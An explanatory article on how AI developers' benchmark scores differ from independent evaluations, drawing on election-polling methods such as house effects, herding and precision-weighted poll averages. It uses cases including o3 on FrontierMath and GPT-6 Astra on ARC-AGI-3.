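# Correcting AI benchmark results for developer bias and selective reporting with methods from election polling

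## What benchmark scores and election polls have in common

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score models, usually by the percentage solved. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare models. Governments have started to use them too. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The same review covers about 100 studies that criticise how people build and use benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

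An election polling firm questions perhaps a thousand people and reports the percentage who favour each candidate. Polls and benchmarks both use a percentage to estimate something nobody can observe directly at the time (how the country will vote, how able the model is), and both results depend on many choices the organisation made in producing them. Statisticians have spent decades studying this problem in polling, including cases where the pollster works for one of the candidates. AI developers are more like those pollsters than like neutral polling firms, because they test their own products and decide which results the public sees.

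### From task set to headline

Suppose a developer announces a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

The developer first had to decide which version of the model to test. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable just has more safeguards. Yet Mythos scored 88.0 and Fable 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents. A safety filter had sometimes interrupted Fable and passed the task to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused or sent to the weaker model.

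The prompt, the text that puts the question to the model, also varies. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, looked at four pieces of software for running GPQA Diamond and found four different wordings and three default values of the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When it varied the prompt and temperature on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that spread could be due to chance.

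Unlike GPQA Diamond, many newer benchmarks require tools, because the model works as an agent that runs programs and edits files over many steps. The harness is the software and settings a tester uses to run a benchmark, including prompts, tools, number of attempts and token budget. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that involve fixing bugs in real software. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moves the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on this benchmark by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15.

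The number of attempts and the token budget can affect scores even on plain questions. Where Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* lists two scores for a Grok model from xAI, the higher one comes from a majority vote over 64 attempts, according to its notes. The token budget limits how much text a model may write, including its reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). According to Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some companies that host the model allow fewer.

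The answers then have to be graded. For GPQA Diamond, a short program looks for the letter the model chose. For free-text answers, a second AI model often acts as judge, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

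Finally, developers choose which results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer. Some of this variation is innocent, since the releases range from chatbots to video generators, but it leaves few benchmarks on which readers can compare all the developers. Developers also choose how to present each score. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan) examines OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o, which gave the model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, as 88.7%. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step but compared it with models that had no such prompt. Under the method used for the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

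Readers can rarely retrace these steps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had reports from both a developer and an outside tester. The outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

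### Who publishes scores

Developers publish benchmark scores in launch announcements and in system cards, which are long technical reports such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They usually print rivals' scores beside their own, often using the rivals' own figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* says that its figures for other companies' models come from those companies unless it notes otherwise. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found that developers reran the competing models under one setup in 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

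Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test leading models, chiefly for security risks. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, set up its public collection of results because it believes the field often relies on developers' claims. Another independent evaluator, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations into an overall Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1. Epoch AI has a combined index too, but that index combines Epoch AI's own runs with scores from the makers of benchmarks and, for older benchmarks, scores from developers' reports.

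Reuel and colleagues found very little double-checking, despite the number of organisations at work. In their collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source, usually an outside leaderboard rather than the developer. Developers were the only source more often for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

### Polls and poll averages

A poll result depends on similar choices. The polling firm decides how to reach people and how to word the question. It weights the answers, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. It also has to guess which respondents will vote and decide how to treat the undecided. Whoever paid for the poll may decide whether to release it.

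A poll average combines many such results into one estimate, and an election forecast adds how wrong that estimate could be. The simplest average is the mean of recent polls. More careful ones weight each poll and correct for the lean of the firm that ran it. The nearest AI counterparts, the Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's index, combine many different benchmarks rather than many readings of one question.

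### Sampling error

Even a tester with no stake in the result gets a number that is partly luck. Sampling error is the error that comes from looking at only some of the people, or some of the questions, that one might have looked at. The usual measure of its size is the standard error:

√( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers, or of voters for a candidate, and n is the number of questions or respondents. For a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 198 gives 0.000644, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.025 or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 80% to 90%. A poll of 1,000 people with a candidate at 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. A two-point lead on GPQA Diamond is a difference of about four questions.

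The formula is a rough guide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approximation behind such intervals breaks down on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as the one in this example. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) notes that scores from repeated runs often vary more than simple sampling predicts, especially when the model works as an agent. When leaderboards publish intervals at all, the intervals tend to be too narrow. Those for Terminal-Bench 2.0 count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they show a clear separation in 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and harness, all 16 pairs overlapped.

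Each new poll reaches new people, so an average of ten polls has much less sampling error than one poll. But ten organisations that run GPQA Diamond all use the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to suit one model, they suit it in all ten results, and averaging the results does not reduce that error.

### Four errors that a bigger sample leaves in place

A house effect is the persistent difference between one organisation's results and those of others measuring the same thing. A bathroom scale that always reads a kilo more than the doctor's has a house effect, and averaging repeated weighings won't remove it. Pollsters' house effects come from the methods they habitually use. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) estimates these effects for US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016 and lists the firms whose average lean was more than half a percentage point. Because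 a house effect is relative, it doesn't show whose results are right. A developer's harness may produce higher scores because it overstates the model's ability, or because the developer knows better than outsiders how to get good work out of the model. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and the leading commercial harnesses for finding out what a model can do at its best, and the two approaches will give different scores.

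Selective release means publishing or withholding a result because of what it shows. Each published result can be accurate and the overall picture still false. Political campaigns release their private polls selectively. In AI, Messing cites Meta, which tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, before publishing the best version's score.

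Herding is adjusting results to resemble those already published, or withholding results that don't. Someone who thinks a jar holds 600 sweets might say 400 after hearing two guesses near 300. A pollster who gets an unusual result shortly before an election is tempted to do the same. AI testers are tempted too, and they have a legitimate reason to question a score far below the developer's, because it often does mean there is a bug. Epoch AI describes evaluators of open models experimenting at length until they can reproduce known scores. If evaluators search for bugs only when their score disagrees with the published one, the results will agree more closely than the evidence warrants.

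Shared error is a bias common to all the organisations measuring something, so averaging their results cannot remove it. If everyone in an office sets their watch by the same slow clock, asking ten of them gives the same wrong time ten times. US polls as a group overstated support for the Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024, as discussed in *Aiming your Gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Forecasters expect some shared error in each election but don't know its direction in advance. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes a passage to this effect from forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, written before the 2024 vote. Faulty questions also cause shared error in benchmark scores. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, and these errors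 lowered every model's score, whoever ran the test.

| Error | In election polling | In AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A poll reaches 1,000 voters out of millions | A benchmark holds 198 questions out of all that its makers could have written |
| House effect | A firm's way of picking likely voters favours one party in poll after poll | A developer's harness allows more attempts or tokens than outside testers allow |
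| Selective release | A campaign publishes only the private polls in which its candidate does well | A developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score |
| Herding | A firm reweights or shelves a poll that differs from the recent average | A tester changes the setup until the score matches the developer's |
| Shared error | Nearly all firms miss the same kind of voter | Every tester uses the same faulty answer key |

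### What published results can reveal

A few researchers have borrowed from survey statistics. Messing named his method "total evaluation error" after total survey error, which treats every stage of a survey as a source of error. He estimates how much of the variation in a score comes from tasks, prompts, judges and other stages, then works out which change would reduce it most. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a benchmark's questions as a finite population, as a survey statistician treats the residents of a country, and uses a regression estimator to make scores for subgroups of questions more precise. Both works deal with noise in a tester's own measurements. No published work seems to propose estimating a lean for each developer, as poll averages do for each pollster.

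Whether that would work depends on which of the five errors analysts can estimate from published results and which need new data. Analysts can largely calculate sampling error once they know the number of tasks. They can detect a house effect only where two organisations have tested the same model on the same benchmark, and Reuel and colleagues had just 180 pairs of model and benchmark with both a developer's report and an outsider's. Selective release and herding leave at most indirect traces, such as too few poor results or too little scatter. Comparing published scores can't reveal shared error, because it cancels out. Pollsters learn its size from the official vote count, but benchmarks have no equivalent, so somebody would have to make a trusted measurement.

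## How far developers' scores differ from independent ones

To estimate how far developers' scores differ from independent ones, an analyst needs matched pairs, each made up of a developer-reported score and an independent score for the same model on the same version of a benchmark. The gap is the developer's score minus the independent score. Two projects have collected gaps from many developers. Epoch AI found no significant gap for any of eight models on GPQA Diamond. Sam Donahue, a research fellow, looked at 194 pairs on a wider set of benchmarks and found that developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average.

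### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and looked up the score the developer had reported. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA Diamond score for its model, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The scores below are percentages, and the gaps and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
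|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

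Epoch AI tested each model separately. It divided the gap between the developer's score and its own by the standard error of its own score, then checked whether the result was beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance one time in twenty. The largest ratio was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large in opposite directions, so no gap was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

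These tests were unlikely to detect a small bias. A gap had to exceed 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to count as significant. If a developer always added two points to its scores, a test with a standard error of 2.7 would detect this about one time in nine. It would miss even a five-point exaggeration more than half the time. So we would expect eight non-significant results if developers report accurately, but they wouldn't be surprising if every developer added two points.

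If developers tend to lean the same way, pooling the eight gaps is a better test, because the random errors partly cancel. The gaps add up to 5.3 points, so the mean is about +0.7. To get its standard error, one squares the eight standard errors, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by eight:

√58.5 / 8 ≈ 0.96

The 95% interval then runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points. Without Mistral, whose figure was not self-reported, the mean is +1.1 with a standard error of 1.0, and the interval runs from −0.9 to +3.1. These results are consistent with an average bias of zero to two points on GPQA Diamond, but not with one of five points.

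Even the pooled interval is probably too wide. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect luck in which 198 questions the benchmark contains. (For Claude Opus 4.1, the formula for sampling error gives 3.1 points, almost the same as Epoch AI's 3.2.) But the developers used the same questions, so that luck affects both scores and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs and differences in setup, and the scatter of the gaps gives a rough idea of its size. The seven self-reported gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0, which puts the 95% interval for their mean at +0.2 to +2.1. That would be a small but real bias. With Mistral included, the interval is −0.7 to +2.0, so the conclusion depends on one model. The small scatter could also be a sign of herding, which needs a separate test.

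GPQA Diamond is also an easy case, because testers' setups can differ in few ways on a multiple-choice test without tools. Epoch AI warns that its result may not hold for other benchmarks.

### Donahue's 194 pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project of the SPAR research fellowship (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), makes a much larger comparison. Donahue mainly wanted to know how far Chinese models trail American ones, but first had to check whether developers' scores were good enough to use. The mean gap between developers' scores and independent ones was +5.0 points (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

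Donahue combined three public collections. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 scores from its own tests. LLM Stats, a site that gathers developers' claims from papers and announcements, supplied 2,315. Epoch AI's database added 353, about half of them from developers. The collections cover 447 models and 291 benchmarks. Most pairs of model and benchmark appear in just one collection, and only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both developers and independent testers to compare the two.

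The collections use different names for the same thing, which makes their scores hard to match. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes using a language model to match the names. The model first groups the names of developers, so that "DeepMind" and "Google DeepMind" count as one. It then groups the names of models within each developer and gives each match a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.85, the software repeats the query three times with more randomness in the answers. It accepts the match if all three answers agree, and otherwise rejects it or flags it for a person to review. Benchmark names go through the same steps, which should keep the 2024 and 2025 editions of a mathematics contest separate.

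The software then checks whether the two scores in a pair come from the same model variant, benchmark version and test setup. Gold pairs pass all three checks, Silver pairs are uncertain on one, and Bronze pairs have openly different setups. The software drops pairs with a different model or benchmark, and separately flags any gap more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's mean as a possible data error. The five points are hard to interpret without a breakdown by tier, because a gap among Bronze pairs may just reflect the different harnesses. The gap among Gold pairs would come closest to showing what developers add to scores when the harness is the same, but the project's summary gives only one mean for all three tiers.

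Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The serious ones include a tendency to select reasoning variants of models, rough rules for putting scores on one scale and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers. The first could make a developer seem to exaggerate even when both scores are right, because the software could pair the developer's score at the highest reasoning setting with an independent run at a lower one. Donahue also relied on a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify matches. The method can't detect training on benchmark questions, because that raises both scores.

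The methodology page seems to contradict the headline when it describes an example of a matched pair. MiMo-V2-Flash has a GPQA Diamond score of 83.7% from the developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis, and the page calls this gap of 0.2 points typical of the overall mean. The mean is 5.0 points, 25 times as large, and 0.2 is far outside the interval around it. The site doesn't reconcile the two statements, and the description is probably a mistake. Still, 0.2 could be an ordinary gap for a single pair. An interval of that width for 194 pairs implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the project's home page, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), describes their distribution as skewed to the right, so some very large gaps pull up the mean. For example, if three quarters of the pairs had a gap of 0.2 points, the rest would have to average about 19 points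 to produce a mean of 5.0.

That would also explain much of the disagreement with Epoch AI. The MiMo example is a GPQA Diamond score, and its gap is about as small as those Epoch AI found on that benchmark. The large gaps presumably come from benchmarks where the setup matters more. If so, subtracting five points from every developer's score would correct far too much on GPQA Diamond and too little on some other benchmarks.

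Most of the independent scores in the collections come from Artificial Analysis, so the five-point mean gap includes whatever lean that firm has. Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, with a p-value of 0.29 on the project's home page and 0.13 on its description page. As with Epoch AI's eight tests, this doesn't show that the two groups lean equally.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

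A large gap can arise because the two scores come from different models. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 and announced a score of just over 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Other leading models scored below 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development, which had already caused controversy by January 2025.

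Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference in scores: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or run it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used. Epoch AI wasn't involved in OpenAI's runs and couldn't tell which of these mattered. Its own harness was fairly restrictive, and in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out.

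The model had also changed, as OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and other products, and users couldn't give it as much computing as the preview had received. ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize left the high-setting result off its leaderboard because the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks. The difference between the two versions was therefore at least 23 points, more than the 15-point gap on FrontierMath. Part of it may be due to training, since OpenAI said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

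So the 15-point gap between the o3 scores shows how far a launch score can be from what customers get, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI exaggerates, because the scores aren't a matched pair. Benchmarks change as well as models. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Anyone who compares a developer's score on the old version with an independent score on the new one will find a gap that the developer didn't cause.

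### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 isolates the effect of the harness better than any of these cases. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the earlier reasoning and one that summarises a long conversation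 instead of truncating it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on games that it doesn't publish. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks.

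| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra at launch. The gap between that and ARC Prize's independent score is zero if one uses ARC Prize's best result with OpenAI's settings, and 37 points if one uses its best result in the standard harness, although ARC Prize tested the same model on the same benchmark both times. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

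ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models, and believes an AI with human-like general ability should manage without special help. OpenAI points out that its customers use the model with both settings on. ARC Prize will now publish both kinds of score, labeled.

The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mixes scores from different harnesses. It lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very big improvement. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level.

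The number of points OpenAI's harness adds ranges from 36 to 80 for one model on one benchmark (last column of the table), partly because scores can't go above 100%. An analyst therefore can't make a pollster-style correction by subtracting the same number from every score. The house effect for a harness would have to depend on the model and its settings, and estimating it would take many more matched pairs.

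### Figures that changed at launch

A developer's own scores can also change within a day or two of a launch, as OpenAI's did for Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from 3 September with the next day's version. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it and put it back up, for reasons that it said had nothing to do with the scores. Several figures changed in the process, and some later changed back.

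| Model and benchmark | First version | Revised version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own ExploitBench test (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
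| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because these settings are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel, the first author of *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, another Stanford researcher, were more suspicious. They said a company can quickly rerun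 tests under different conditions, which helps its marketing. They also noted that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

Four of the eight revisions made OpenAI's Astra look better in comparison, and the other four helped one of the other models, so the table doesn't support TNW's claim that the revisions mostly favoured OpenAI. The largest revision favoured Astra. It lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 by almost ten points, to 78%, before the score rose to 83% and then returned to 87.8%. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of them public, so the three scores correspond to 32, 34 and 36 correct answers out of the remaining 41, and the initial drop was a difference of four problems.

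OpenAI gave more than one reason for the ExploitBench figure. It told Forlini that 11.5% came from a reasoning level that GPT-5.6 Sol's customers can't buy. In a footnote to the announcement, it instead attributed the lower figure to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which real customers wouldn't face, and said the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Neither figure therefore measures how well the version customers can buy does this kind of hacking without the turn limit.

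According to another note in OpenAI's announcement, each score is the maximum at any effort level. Taking the maximum pushes scores up even when every run is accurate. If a model is equally good at five effort levels, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score may be slightly inflated in this way. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which ARC Prize measured with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. The published table gives 99.9%, which ARC Prize measured with the same adapter at high effort. There is no obvious reason why thinking less should help, so the extra 1.3 points may be luck. An outside tester who runs a model once at a fixed setting will tend to get a lower score than a developer who reports the best of several.

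Some scores from this launch differ because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, and OpenAI's table lists a rate of 4.2%. Artificial Analysis tested factual knowledge, while OpenAI tested whether the model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities.

### Independent evaluators lean too

All these comparisons treat the independent score as the reference, but independent testers have house effects too. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. It gave every model the same generic agent software and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task. An analyst who subtracted CAISI's scores from developers' scores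 would therefore find a gap even if the developers reported exactly what they measured. On GPQA Diamond, however, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result.

Technical failures also tend to lower independent scores. When Epoch AI first ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of 290 problems still failed after at least ten attempts because of errors in the connection to Google's servers. Epoch AI counted them as wrong. The model scored 10%, and might have scored up to seven points higher without the failures. A later run had no such problem. The way a tester connects to a model can matter even when nothing fails. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with users, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI also found that companies hosting open models served a newer model noticeably worse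 than established ones. Because readers want independent results as soon as a model comes out, many tests are run when such bugs are most common.

Developers usually know their models better than outsiders do, so gaps would be positive on average even without dishonesty. A matched pair alone can't show how much of a gap comes from inflation by the developer and how much from a poor setup by the tester. Rerunning the developer's exact harness could separate the two, but developers rarely publish enough detail to do this. For benchmarks where the model works as an agent, Reuel and colleagues found that every result in their collection lacked a description of the agent's plan and limits.

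### How few pairs there are

Few models have both a developer's score and an independent score on the same benchmark, and this shortage limits any correction more than the size of the gap between the scores does. Reuel and colleagues counted 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark in public sources. Of these, 98.2% have scores from only one party, which leaves about 900 with more than one source. Only 180 of all the combinations, or one in 277, have both kinds of score.

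Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same model, benchmark and metric. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the groups (51.9%). This share doesn't measure developer bias, because some groups may compare one outside tester with another and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for sampling error. The share also depends on what counts as a comparison. In the same study, it is only 7.2% for all combinations with more than one reporting party.

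Developers' own reports won't supply the missing independent scores soon. Türkoğlu found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation, while 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Copying makes the evidence look broader than it is, because a rival's inflated score can appear in several reports without anyone having checked it. Benchmarks also drop out of use just as pairs of developer and independent scores accumulate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that models had seen some of the tasks during training, and recommends that other developers stop reporting the benchmark too. Polling firms keep asking much the same question, so their records from earlier elections stay useful, but a developer's record on SWE-bench Verified may be little help in estimating its bias on the next benchmark.

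## How poll averages estimate and remove a pollster's bias

The matched pairs for AI models are spread thinly over many models and benchmarks. Election forecasters have an easier job because several firms measure the same thing at about the same time. In the 2004 Australian federal campaign, five organisations published 66 polls in less than four months. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) used these polls to estimate public opinion and each pollster's house effect together. Newer poll averages use most of the same ideas.

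### Weighting polls by precision

If polls have no bias, combining them is simple. In Jackman's example, one poll of 1,400 people puts the governing Coalition at 53% and another of 2,500 people puts it at 50%. The plain average is 51.5%, but the larger poll has less sampling error and so deserves more weight. The precision of a poll is one divided by the square of its standard error, and the pooled estimate weights each result by its precision:

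(precision of A × result of A + precision of B × result of B) / (precision of A + precision of B)

The two polls have standard errors of 1.33 and 1.00 points, which give precisions of 0.56 and 1.00. The pooled estimate is (0.56 × 53 + 1.00 × 50) / 1.56, or 51.1%. Its precision is the sum of the two polls' precisions, so it has less sampling error than either poll. Jackman puts its margin of error at 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls.

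If both polls are biased three points towards the opposition, the pooled estimate is too, and its smaller margin of error makes the wrong answer look more certain. Jackman had good reason to suspect bias in the 2004 polls. In the second half of that year, they put the Coalition anywhere from 42% to 54%, a wider range than its results in 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls.

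### Jackman's model

Jackman assumed that each poll result is a sum of three things:

poll result = opinion on that day (α) + the firm's house effect (δ) + sampling noise

The size of the sampling noise follows from the number of respondents. The house effect stays the same throughout the campaign. Opinion can change, but only gradually:

opinion today = opinion yesterday + a small random change

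Statisticians call such a sequence a random walk. Under this model, a poll taken on Monday is strong evidence about opinion on Tuesday but weak evidence about opinion a month later. Jackman estimated the typical size of the daily change from the polls, assuming only that its standard deviation was below one percentage point. That left about 120 unknown numbers to estimate from 66 polls: opinion on each of 114 days, five house effects and the size of the daily change. This is possible only because the random walk links opinion on each day to opinion on the days before and after.

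The model separates a firm's lean from real changes in opinion by comparing firms over time. If one firm's results are consistently lower than those of other firms polling in the same weeks, the best explanation is a house effect. A fall in all the firms' results together is best explained by a change in opinion.

Jackman also set opinion on the last day equal to the official result, 52.74% for the Coalition. The estimates below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the firm understated the Coalition's support.

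| Pollster | Interviews | House effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |
| Roy Morgan | Almost all face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.6 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.8 |
| Average of the five | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 |

The three telephone pollsters did best. The only firm that polled over the internet used respondents who had chosen to take part, so Jackman couldn't tell whether the medium or the self-selection caused its error.

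Some of the bias came from calculations that pollsters made after the interviews. Australians rank the candidates, and the figures above are "two-party preferred" shares, in which each supporter of a minor party counts for whichever main party they rank higher. Pollsters estimated these preferences in different ways. On first preferences alone, Newspoll's house effect was only −1.4 points, which Jackman couldn't distinguish from zero. A house effect therefore reflects a firm's whole procedure for producing a particular figure, and the same firm can have different house effects for closely related figures.

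The intervals are three to four points wide, even though Jackman had thousands of interviews from each firm and knew the election result. With less data, an analyst could detect only very large leans.

### Why the model needs a fixed point

Without the election result, the polls would fit many different answers equally well. Take any constant c, add it to opinion on every day, and subtract it from every house effect:

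(α + c) + (δ − c) = α + δ

The predicted poll results are the same for every value of c, so c can't be determined from polls alone, however many there are. If the polls average 50%, true support may be 50% with no average bias among pollsters, or 53% with an average bias of three points towards the opposition.

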